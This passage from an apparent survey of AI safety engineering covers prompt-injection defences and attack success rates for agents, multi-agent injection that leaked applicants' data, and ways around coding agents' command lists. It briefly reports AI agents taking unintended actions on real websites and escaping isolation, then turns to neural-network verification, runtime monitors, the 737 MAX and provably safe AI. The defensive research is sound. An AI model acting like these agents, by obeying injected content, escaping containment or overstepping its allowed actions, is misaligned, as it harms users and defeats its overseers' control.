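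*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to the defence. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52% of the time with no defence, 33% with the filter DataFilter, 28% with PIGuard and 15% with Protect AI's detector. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. The stronger filters, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, also reduced the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model, and they gave no guarantee of protection.

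CaMeL fails many tasks because the user's request leaves the actions to be determined by outside data. If someone asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner can't write the program without reading the list. Such requests are also the most dangerous. With no defence, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where outside content determined the action, and in at most 64% where the user had specified it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by eleven researchers who openly accept that their designs make agents safer by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

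Newer models resist attacks better even without CaMeL. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 fixed attacks on each of several undefended models, none succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36% against the older GPT-4.1. They warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have found successful attacks on every leading model tried. Even a 1% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people, and one success could empty an account. The model's own resistance may be enough for an agent that only sorts newsletters.

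### Successors that try to lower the cost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built by Microsoft researchers. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of having to write the whole program at the start, and the system hides untrusted results from the planner by storing them in variables. If the next step depends on something in a hidden email, such as whether it requests a meeting, the planner can query a reader that can answer only yes or no. An attacker may still make the answer false, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction.

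The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. Tool Filter, a defence that has a model decide at the start which tools the task needs, let through 20 attacks. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with policies. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policies doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points.

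Two other systems, Progent and ROPE, interfere less with ordinary tasks. Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, neither reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by more than 7 percentage points, although adaptive attacks still succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. A third system, DRIFT, combines restrictions on actions with a model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. On GPT-4o-mini, it reduced task completion by 18 points, and adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues found that their search for attacks generally worked better against defences with a learned component, such as DRIFT.

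Randori, the third agent in the banking table, addresses the weaknesses in CaMeL's interpreter. Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used the proof assistant Lean to verify that its interpreter doesn't leak labelled information, apart from limited signals such as whether a program finishes. The agent first tests its program on artificial data until it works, so real untrusted data can't influence the retries.

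Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL partly because its planner can declare in advance that the program may use a particular untrusted value, such as the amount on a bill. Garby and colleagues call this endorsement. Both successful attacks on Randori used an altered payment file that the planner had endorsed. When the researchers removed endorsement, every attack failed with the two models they tried, but the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 67 to 56 out of 96. The proof covers how the interpreter handles labels and endorsements, but not whether the planner should have endorsed a value.

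*CaMeLoT* addresses a different limitation. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, which makes it hard to express a rule about the whole task, such as "close every incident ticket before you finish". It can also waste work. If a security team's policy requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the plan omits that step, CaMeL detects the violation only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths and use a model checker, a program that searches such diagrams exhaustively, to find violations before the agent does anything. The planner then receives the offending path and tries to repair the plan. The translation simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

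### Teams of agents and agents that use a screen

Companies increasingly connect several agents, with one instructing the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the system as a whole. If one agent copies text from a database into a message to a second agent, the second agent's planner treats the whole message as a trusted request. In their demonstration, an attack passed between agents this way and sent job applicants' details to an outsider, although every agent had followed its own plan.

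Their fix gives each message separate parts for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix.

In tests on industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. A company that also wanted to control where data goes would probably see a larger drop, because these tests used no policies beyond the separation itself.

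Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because the planner has to anticipate every window and error message without seeing any of them. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that a typical plan needed 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could use misleading content on a page to send the agent down the wrong branch, such as one that led to a malicious website.

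Policies are of little help when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A rule can check who will receive an email, but a click at a certain point might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is displayed. To distinguish the two, the system has to interpret the screen image, so it again relies on a learned model that an attacker can try to fool.

### Lists of commands in coding agents

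Coding agents run commands in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. Many let the user list commands that the agent may run without asking, or commands that it must never run. These lists are short and easy to read, but researchers have repeatedly published ways to bypass them in popular coding agents. In 2025, for example, Anthropic fixed a flaw in how its agent Claude Code interpreted commands. The flaw could let an untrusted command run without the user's approval.

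A terminal command is a small program, and there are many ways to write one that deletes a file. A list of forbidden commands therefore has the same weakness as a list of forbidden phrases, which David C advises against relying on. A list of allowed commands is safer, but an approved program may start other programs, and the code that checks a command may interpret it differently from the terminal that runs it. Yang's pattern-matching rules also missed many dangerous actions of kinds they weren't written to catch.

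A payment tool is much easier to control than a terminal, because a rule can check each of its few inputs, such as the payee and the amount. Developers can make written policies more reliable by giving an agent a few narrow tools instead of a terminal. If the agent needs a terminal, they can run it on an isolated computer that holds nothing valuable, so that a gap in the rules does less harm.

Anthropic chose a hard limit of this sort in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. If an agent can't make web requests, nobody has to decide which ones are dangerous, but developers also can't run any test that needs the live web. The isolation must also block every way out, and OpenAI's did not when its agents escaped in July 2026.

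## Aircraft collision avoidance: a neural network checked by proof and by rules

A rule that limits an agent's actions can prevent a harm only as well as it defines that harm. Aviation researchers have an unusually exact definition of a near mid-air collision, which they count when two aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet of each other. A computer can check this from a few measurements, so researchers can try to prove that a neural network never steers an aircraft into such an encounter.

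### From a table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system designed for unmanned aircraft. It has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until the two reach the same height, and the system's own previous advice. It recommends one of five actions, either carrying on or turning left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

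Its designers did not write the advice by hand. They put a cost on near-collisions and a smaller cost on unnecessary turns, and had a computer work out the cheapest action in every situation. The score of action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′ at the next step. The sum covers every possible s′, and the minimum reflects the assumption that the system chooses the best action a′ from then on. The system takes the action with the lowest score.

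As an invented example, suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a turn carries a penalty of 20. If the risk of a near-collision is 1% when the aircraft flies straight and 0.1% when it turns, the expected penalty is 100 for flying straight and 10 + 20 = 30 for turning, so the aircraft should turn. If both risks were ten times smaller, the expected penalty would be 10 for flying straight and 21 for turning, and a turn would be a false alarm.

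The table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers aircraft carried, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks did as well as the table in simulation, and splitting the table among several small networks made them about as fast as a table lookup. The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous recommendations, and needed less than 3 megabytes.

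A computer can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite. A network also gives answers for all the values between those entries. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that such tests can't rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

### A proof about two units

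The ACAS Xu networks consist of units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLUs, whose output y is their sum:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Testing can't prove this, because x can take infinitely many values.

A quick method is to work out the range of each unit separately. Each outputs a number between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores that the two units are never both positive.

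A slower method splits the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the first case would have led to a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

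Many verification tools combine the two methods, calculating ranges first and splitting into cases when the ranges are too loose. The number of cases can be enormous, since a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means every known method can take impractically long on some networks. Tools succeed in practice by ruling out huge numbers of combinations at once.

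### The first proofs

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Earlier verification tools had handled only 10 or 20 units, so when Katz and colleagues built a tool called Reluplex and tried it on these networks in 2017, they were attempting something much larger. They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks tried | Result | Total time |
|---|---:|---|---:|
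| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for carrying on stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never to carry on | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the height difference is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Not given |
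| If the height difference is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is to carry on or repeat it | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property stated that carrying on should never be the worst-scoring action when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached an answer. The developers decided that these failures were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The attempt to prove the property had revealed that the specification was too strict.

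Reluplex carried out these proofs in ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been too slow. The team measured the rounding errors and kept them small but could not guarantee that they never affected a result.

### Good advice that ends in a near-collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. A network could satisfy all ten and still let two aircraft collide, because the outcome depends on a long series of recommendations and on how the aircraft responds. Hand-written code can also meet its specification and still be unsafe, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

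*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the whole loop, in which the system gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the system measures again a second later. It makes the task easier for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

The researchers divided all the possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million small groups and worked backwards from each. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether their advice would have led from there to the near-collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier position remained, that group was unreachable. If they got back to a moment when the intruder was still outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles), they had found a route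 from a safe start to a near-collision.

They rounded the position, speed and heading before giving them to the network, so that the number of possible inputs was finite. They could then run the network on every rounded input, without analysing its ReLUs.

The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks without rounding, the near-collisions still happened. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range but couldn't get clear in time. A longer range might fix that. In another, more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and would have stayed clear without the system, but the networks turned it back.

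Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. Each batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average when both aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when their relative height was changing. In the second case, about 93% of batches would contain no near-collisions, so a developer who ran just one could easily have concluded that the system was safe.

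They obtained one proof, which shows that under their assumptions the system never allows a near-collision if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The computer checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. However, the proof applies only to a version that rounds its inputs, which in effect turns the network back into a large table. At speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, even the version without rounding could fail.

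### Verification in 2026

Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest that still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties, which make up 186 questions. Three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex had needed 50 hours for one of them and had failed to answer several others. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

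The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck, which Bak and a colleague had built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Hard problems remain even for small image classifiers. The best tool settled 63% of one new set of 60 questions, which included 36 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle or had spent more than 100 seconds on in earlier trials.

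The tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require each tool to produce a proof along with its answer. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, and users would not have to trust the tool.

The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million weights. That is about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network, but far fewer than the 12 billion in Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter for language models. For the image classifier, the contest covers only whether small changes to the pixels of a particular picture could change its label, not how the network behaves on all possible pictures.

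For a language model, the range of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a checker that can only run the model may have to try them all. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. A tool that reads the weights can cover many inputs at once, as the two-case proof did, but somebody must first describe those inputs mathematically. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks also usually give up completeness. The bounds they calculate are correct but often too loose to decide the question, like the range of 0 to 2 in the small example.

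*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) made a start on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, by trying to certify that the model's next token would stay the same if the numbers representing a given text changed very slightly. Eliminating false certificates required raising a safety factor from 1.5 to 2, which reduced the share of cases certified at one size of change from 54% to 40%. Even a perfect result would show only that one token is stable, not that it is harmless.

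The contest also includes a test that comes close to verifying a text filter. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions, and generated many rewordings of each sentence. A language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence, and the tools had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The designers suggest that such classifiers could screen the inputs to larger systems.

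The classifiers have only about 4,000 weights each, so the proofs are feasible. But the guarantee covers lists of numbers produced by a much larger, unverified model. If an attacker finds a new wording whose list falls outside the box, the proof does not cover it.

### A simple program that can take over

When a learned controller is too complex to verify, engineers can instead verify a much simpler program, called a runtime monitor, that checks its behavior as it runs. The monitor leaves the controller in charge until the aircraft is at risk of crossing a safety limit, then switches control to a simple backup.

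Suppose a delivery drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 25 metres from the wall, the learned controller outputs a command to hold this speed for another second. That would leave the drone 15 metres away, with enough room to stop, so the monitor allows it. At 15 metres, the controller outputs the same command. That would leave only 5 metres, so the monitor brakes instead, and the drone stops 5 metres from the wall.

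The general condition uses the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. Call this set R. For the drone, R contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d is at least v²/10. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the system is in state x and takes action u, and let b(x) be the backup's action. The design needs two things:

1. Every state in R is safe, and the backup never leaves R: if x is in R, then f(x, b(x)) is in R.
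2. The monitor allows the controller's action u only if f(x, u) is in R. Otherwise it uses b(x).

If the system starts in R, it stays in R, by the same argument that proved the daily payment limit. The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses u, so it applies to a network with 13,000 weights and to one with a trillion. If the surroundings are unpredictable, both conditions must hold for every possibility the designers allow for, such as any gust of wind up to a stated strength.

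The proof makes assumptions about everything else, and the drone can hit the wall if any of them is false. If the distance sensor reads 6 metres too far, the monitor will calculate that the second proposal leaves 11 metres when it really leaves 5. If rain has weakened the brakes so that they slow the drone by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs almost 17 metres to stop, and braking 15 metres from the wall is too late. Designers can allow for such errors by making R smaller, but the monitor will then interrupt more flights that would have been safe. The safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers involves the same trade-off, but here anyone can calculate its size.

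The hardest assumption in collision avoidance is about the other aircraft. Bak and Tran note that no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that deliberately gives chase. Any guarantee from a monitor for ACAS Xu would therefore depend on an assumed limit on the intruder's manoeuvres, and would not hold if the intruder exceeded that limit.

### Learning behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, so it may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a monitor, called a shield, that also works during training. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the pump never runs after the tank is empty". An algorithm builds the shield from these rules and a simplified model of the surroundings.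 The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice.

The shield depends on the rules, the simplified model, and the inputs and actions it observes, but not on how the learner works inside. In the experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned better. Safety and performance conflict less here than with the text filters, perhaps because a learner gains little from repeating crashes. The main drawback is that engineers need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

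### What certification asks for

Developers of aircraft software must normally trace their code to written requirements and show that it does nothing the requirements don't call for. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights this way, so developers who use one need another kind of evidence.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace for the previous year's contest. Collins says that safety-critical functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to win approval, and it considers tests of a network's correctness and robustness crucial for showing that the network has no unintended functions. In 2023, Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a joint report on using formal methods for this kind of "learning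 assurance".

The benchmark uses networks that estimate an aircraft part's remaining life. Collins asks for three kinds of proof: that small errors in the sensor readings change the estimate only slightly, that the estimate moves in the right direction as readings get better or worse, and that it stays within an expected range under stated conditions. In 2026 seven tools answered all 62 questions. These guarantees are useful for a maintenance schedule, but the first two kinds apply only near the sample readings. As the ACAS Xu case showed, a system that steers an aircraft also needs evidence about the whole control loop.

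Guidance on functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must fail safely, also allows monitors. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report, covers both learned components inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment. In the second arrangement, engineers mainly have to prove that the conventional safety function works, and it is simpler than the AI it supervises.

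### Monitors for conversations and agents

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) try to apply runtime monitors to language models. They argue that many harms in therapy or education build up gradually. For example, a tutor's explanations may become too advanced over many turns, even though no single reply is bad enough for a filter to block.

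Grounded Observer uses one model to propose a reply and a second, the observer, to check it against written constraints and the course of the conversation. The observer can block the reply, ask for a new one or redirect the conversation. Staff can change the constraints without retraining the first model. Its developers have used the system for small talk, for autism therapy at home and to help calm pupils in schools.

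Ramnauth and colleagues say that the system offers no formal guarantees, because the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into exact criteria. It has no reliable sensor for a child's distress, no physical model of how the child will react to a sentence, and no formula for identifying conversations that can still end well. It has to estimate all three with a learned model, so it is more like a classifier guard with a longer memory than the drone's monitor.

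The design carries over much better to agents with narrow tools. The daily payment limit of £500 is already a complete runtime monitor. Its state is the running total, it uses addition in place of a physical model, and its backup is to refuse any payment that would exceed the limit. For other tasks, refusing to act may not be a safe backup. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database could leave some records in neither place.

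## The Boeing 737 MAX and the proposal for provably safe AI

The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case for the usual defense of hand-written code, which is that people can read it before it does harm. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, ordinary flight-control software kept pushing the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading. The software's rules fit in a paragraph, and the US regulator had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

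### What the software did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains in its review of the aircraft that this made the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as close to a stall. US rules require the pilot to feel more resistance there. Boeing chose to meet this requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

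MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When this angle was high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Three features of the original design combined badly. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. It could also act repeatedly. A pilot who felt the nose drop would press a switch to trim it back up, and releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Finally, each command moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount, regardless of its current position. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2 units each time and the pilot reverses only 1 before releasing the switch. After five rounds, it is 5 units out of position. On the real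 aircraft, several commands put the stabiliser so far out that the crew could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and nobody noticed the error when mechanics installed it. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

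### How certification missed the danger

Before certification, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS malfunctioned. According to the Indonesian investigators' findings, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and it did not consider repeated false activations. It rated the hazard "major", which in aviation is two grades below "catastrophic". The Lion Air crew took longer than three seconds to respond, and the investigators concluded that the assumptions about crew responses were wrong.

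Boeing had some evidence of this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, describes a test scenario in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took about ten seconds to respond, with a catastrophic result. The staff also found that pilots did not know about MCAS because their material no longer mentioned it. The software did what it was programmed to do, but the staff found that the system did not meet Boeing's own design requirements, so a gap in the specification does not fully explain the failure.

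Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff took that as evidence against the regulations, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed in under five months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the staff also blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, concealment, and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and readable code is of little use if the people reading it have a reason not to find problems.

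The reliance on a single sensor was easy to see, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the Indonesian investigators listed it among nine contributing factors. But even an honest reader of the code could have missed the danger, because it depended on how two pilots would respond to many alarms at once, and the code doesn't contain that information.

### Finding the fault and repairing it

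A week after the first crash, the FAA had evidence of a possible cause. On 7 November 2018 it ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. This first fix relied on the same assumption as the original design, that pilots would recognise the problem and react in time. The FAA also told Boeing to deal with the software, but the aircraft were still flying with the old version when the second crash happened four months later.

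The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when satellite tracking data, wreckage and the Lion Air flight recorder together suggested a link between the accidents. The ban lasted just over 20 months, until 18 November 2020. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the new flight-control software.

| Original rule | Revised rule |
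|---|---|
| Use one angle-of-attack sensor | Compare both, and ignore the reading if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Act again five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | Act once, and not again until the angle has returned to low |
| Move the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it is | Stop at a limit that leaves the pilot enough control with the column alone |

Anyone can read these changes and predict much of what they do, which is impossible with a retrained classifier. The first rule still has a visible gap, because two sensors that are wrong by similar amounts in the same direction would pass the comparison. The other two rules limit the damage if that happens.

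Checking the rules took much more work than reading them. More than 40 FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review, and the agency analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. The tests included stalls with MCAS on and off, because a rule that switches a system off is safe only if the aircraft can fly without it. The review also found a fault that neither crash had revealed. A very unlikely failure in the flight-control computer, for example in a single circuit, could move the stabiliser and require the crew to respond promptly. Boeing added a monitor to detect and stop stabiliser commands caused by such a failure.

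The most important change was that, after the review, safe flight could no longer depend on the assumption that the crew would quickly carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The new design is supposed to be safe even if pilots react slowly, so Boeing did not need a better estimate of their reaction times.

### What proof adds to reading

Plenty of software has faults of a simpler kind, where the code doesn't do what its programmers intended. Careful reading finds some of them. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that embarrassing security flaws keep appearing even in basic components such as bash, a program that runs commands on many of the world's servers. A flaw discovered in bash in 2014 had been in its code since 1989, where anyone could have read it. AI models such as Mythos 5 have since made this kind of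 search much easier, and within a week they may find flaws in an old program that years of human review missed.

Compilers offer a good comparison between testing and proof. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor, so anyone who audits a program's source code is also trusting the compiler to translate it correctly. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. If several compilers translate the same program and the translated versions print different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler it tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

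CompCert's developers wrote it together with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what a program does. In a passage quoted in the blog post *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), Yang and colleagues call it striking that CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the middle end of every other compiler they tested. The middle end is the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler for which Csmith could find no wrong code, even after about six years of processor time.

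This is strong evidence that proofs work in practice, because the people looking for failures had an independent tool and no reason to favor CompCert. A proof needs mathematical objects and a complete statement of correct behavior. A compiler has both, because programs are mathematical objects and a correct compiler is one whose translated program behaves like the original. The proof did not cover every part of CompCert, and it does not establish that the original program was a good idea, so CompCert would have translated the first version of MCAS faithfully.

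### A guarantee before deployment

Some researchers want to require something similar of AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that tests alone can't supply one. It notes that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

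Their design has three parts, which the delivery drone from the collision-avoidance case can illustrate:

| Part | What it provides | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of what each action would lead to | A drone moving at speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop |
| Safety specification | A precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable | The drone never touches the wall |
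| Verifier | A proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system meets the specification in the model | The argument that a drone which can still stop stays able to stop |

Nobody has to understand the AI itself, because the verifier can reject its proposals, as the drone's monitor does.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Specifications run from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people want in every situation. A specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI is at level 2, which fairly describes the constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Automated red-teaming is at level 4, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where a developer can calculate how much of the range of possible inputs a test has left uncovered.

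The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and it can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in a million per step, the probability that 1,000 steps are all safe is at least 99.9%. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that figure falls to about 37%. If each step lasts a second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

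Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the paper's core authors, has long argued that developers should design AI to be safe from the start instead of adding safety afterwards. The paper cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

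One example of Russell's approach is a design he helped develop, which treats the relationship between a person and an AI as a game in which both want the same outcome but only the person knows what it is. The AI then has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because the person's reactions are its best evidence about the goal. Such a system would treat an order to stop as useful information, while a system with a fixed goal might treat it as an obstacle. The design's weakness is that the AI needs a correct account of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited data often fits several different sets of wishes equally well.

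Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with general abilities comparable to a human's. They rely on proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula proposed in 1998, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. In their plan, powerful processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would run only programs with such a proof, so even someone who had downloaded a model could not misuse it on that hardware. They expect most of these programs to be ordinary code, with neural networks helping to discover the algorithms. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which software extracted an addition procedure from a trained network, rewrote it in Python and proved that it adds any numbers correctly. He argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as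 selling a drug without them is.

### Harms that resist a precise statement

A rule for the drone is easy to state because touching a wall is a physical event. Dalrymple and colleagues find it hard to define what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

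Using a measurable substitute for harm, such as user complaints, can fail because a capable system strongly optimized to reduce complaints may do so in ways unrelated to safety, such as discouraging people from complaining. Economists call this Goodhart's law. The same difficulty applies to deception, because a true statement can mislead, and to helping a weapon-maker, because a vaccine laboratory can use the same protocol.

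Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. He shows that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone does not rule out useful checks, since neural-network verification is also NP-complete and tools still succeeded on ACAS Xu. The lack of a definition of harm is a bigger obstacle.

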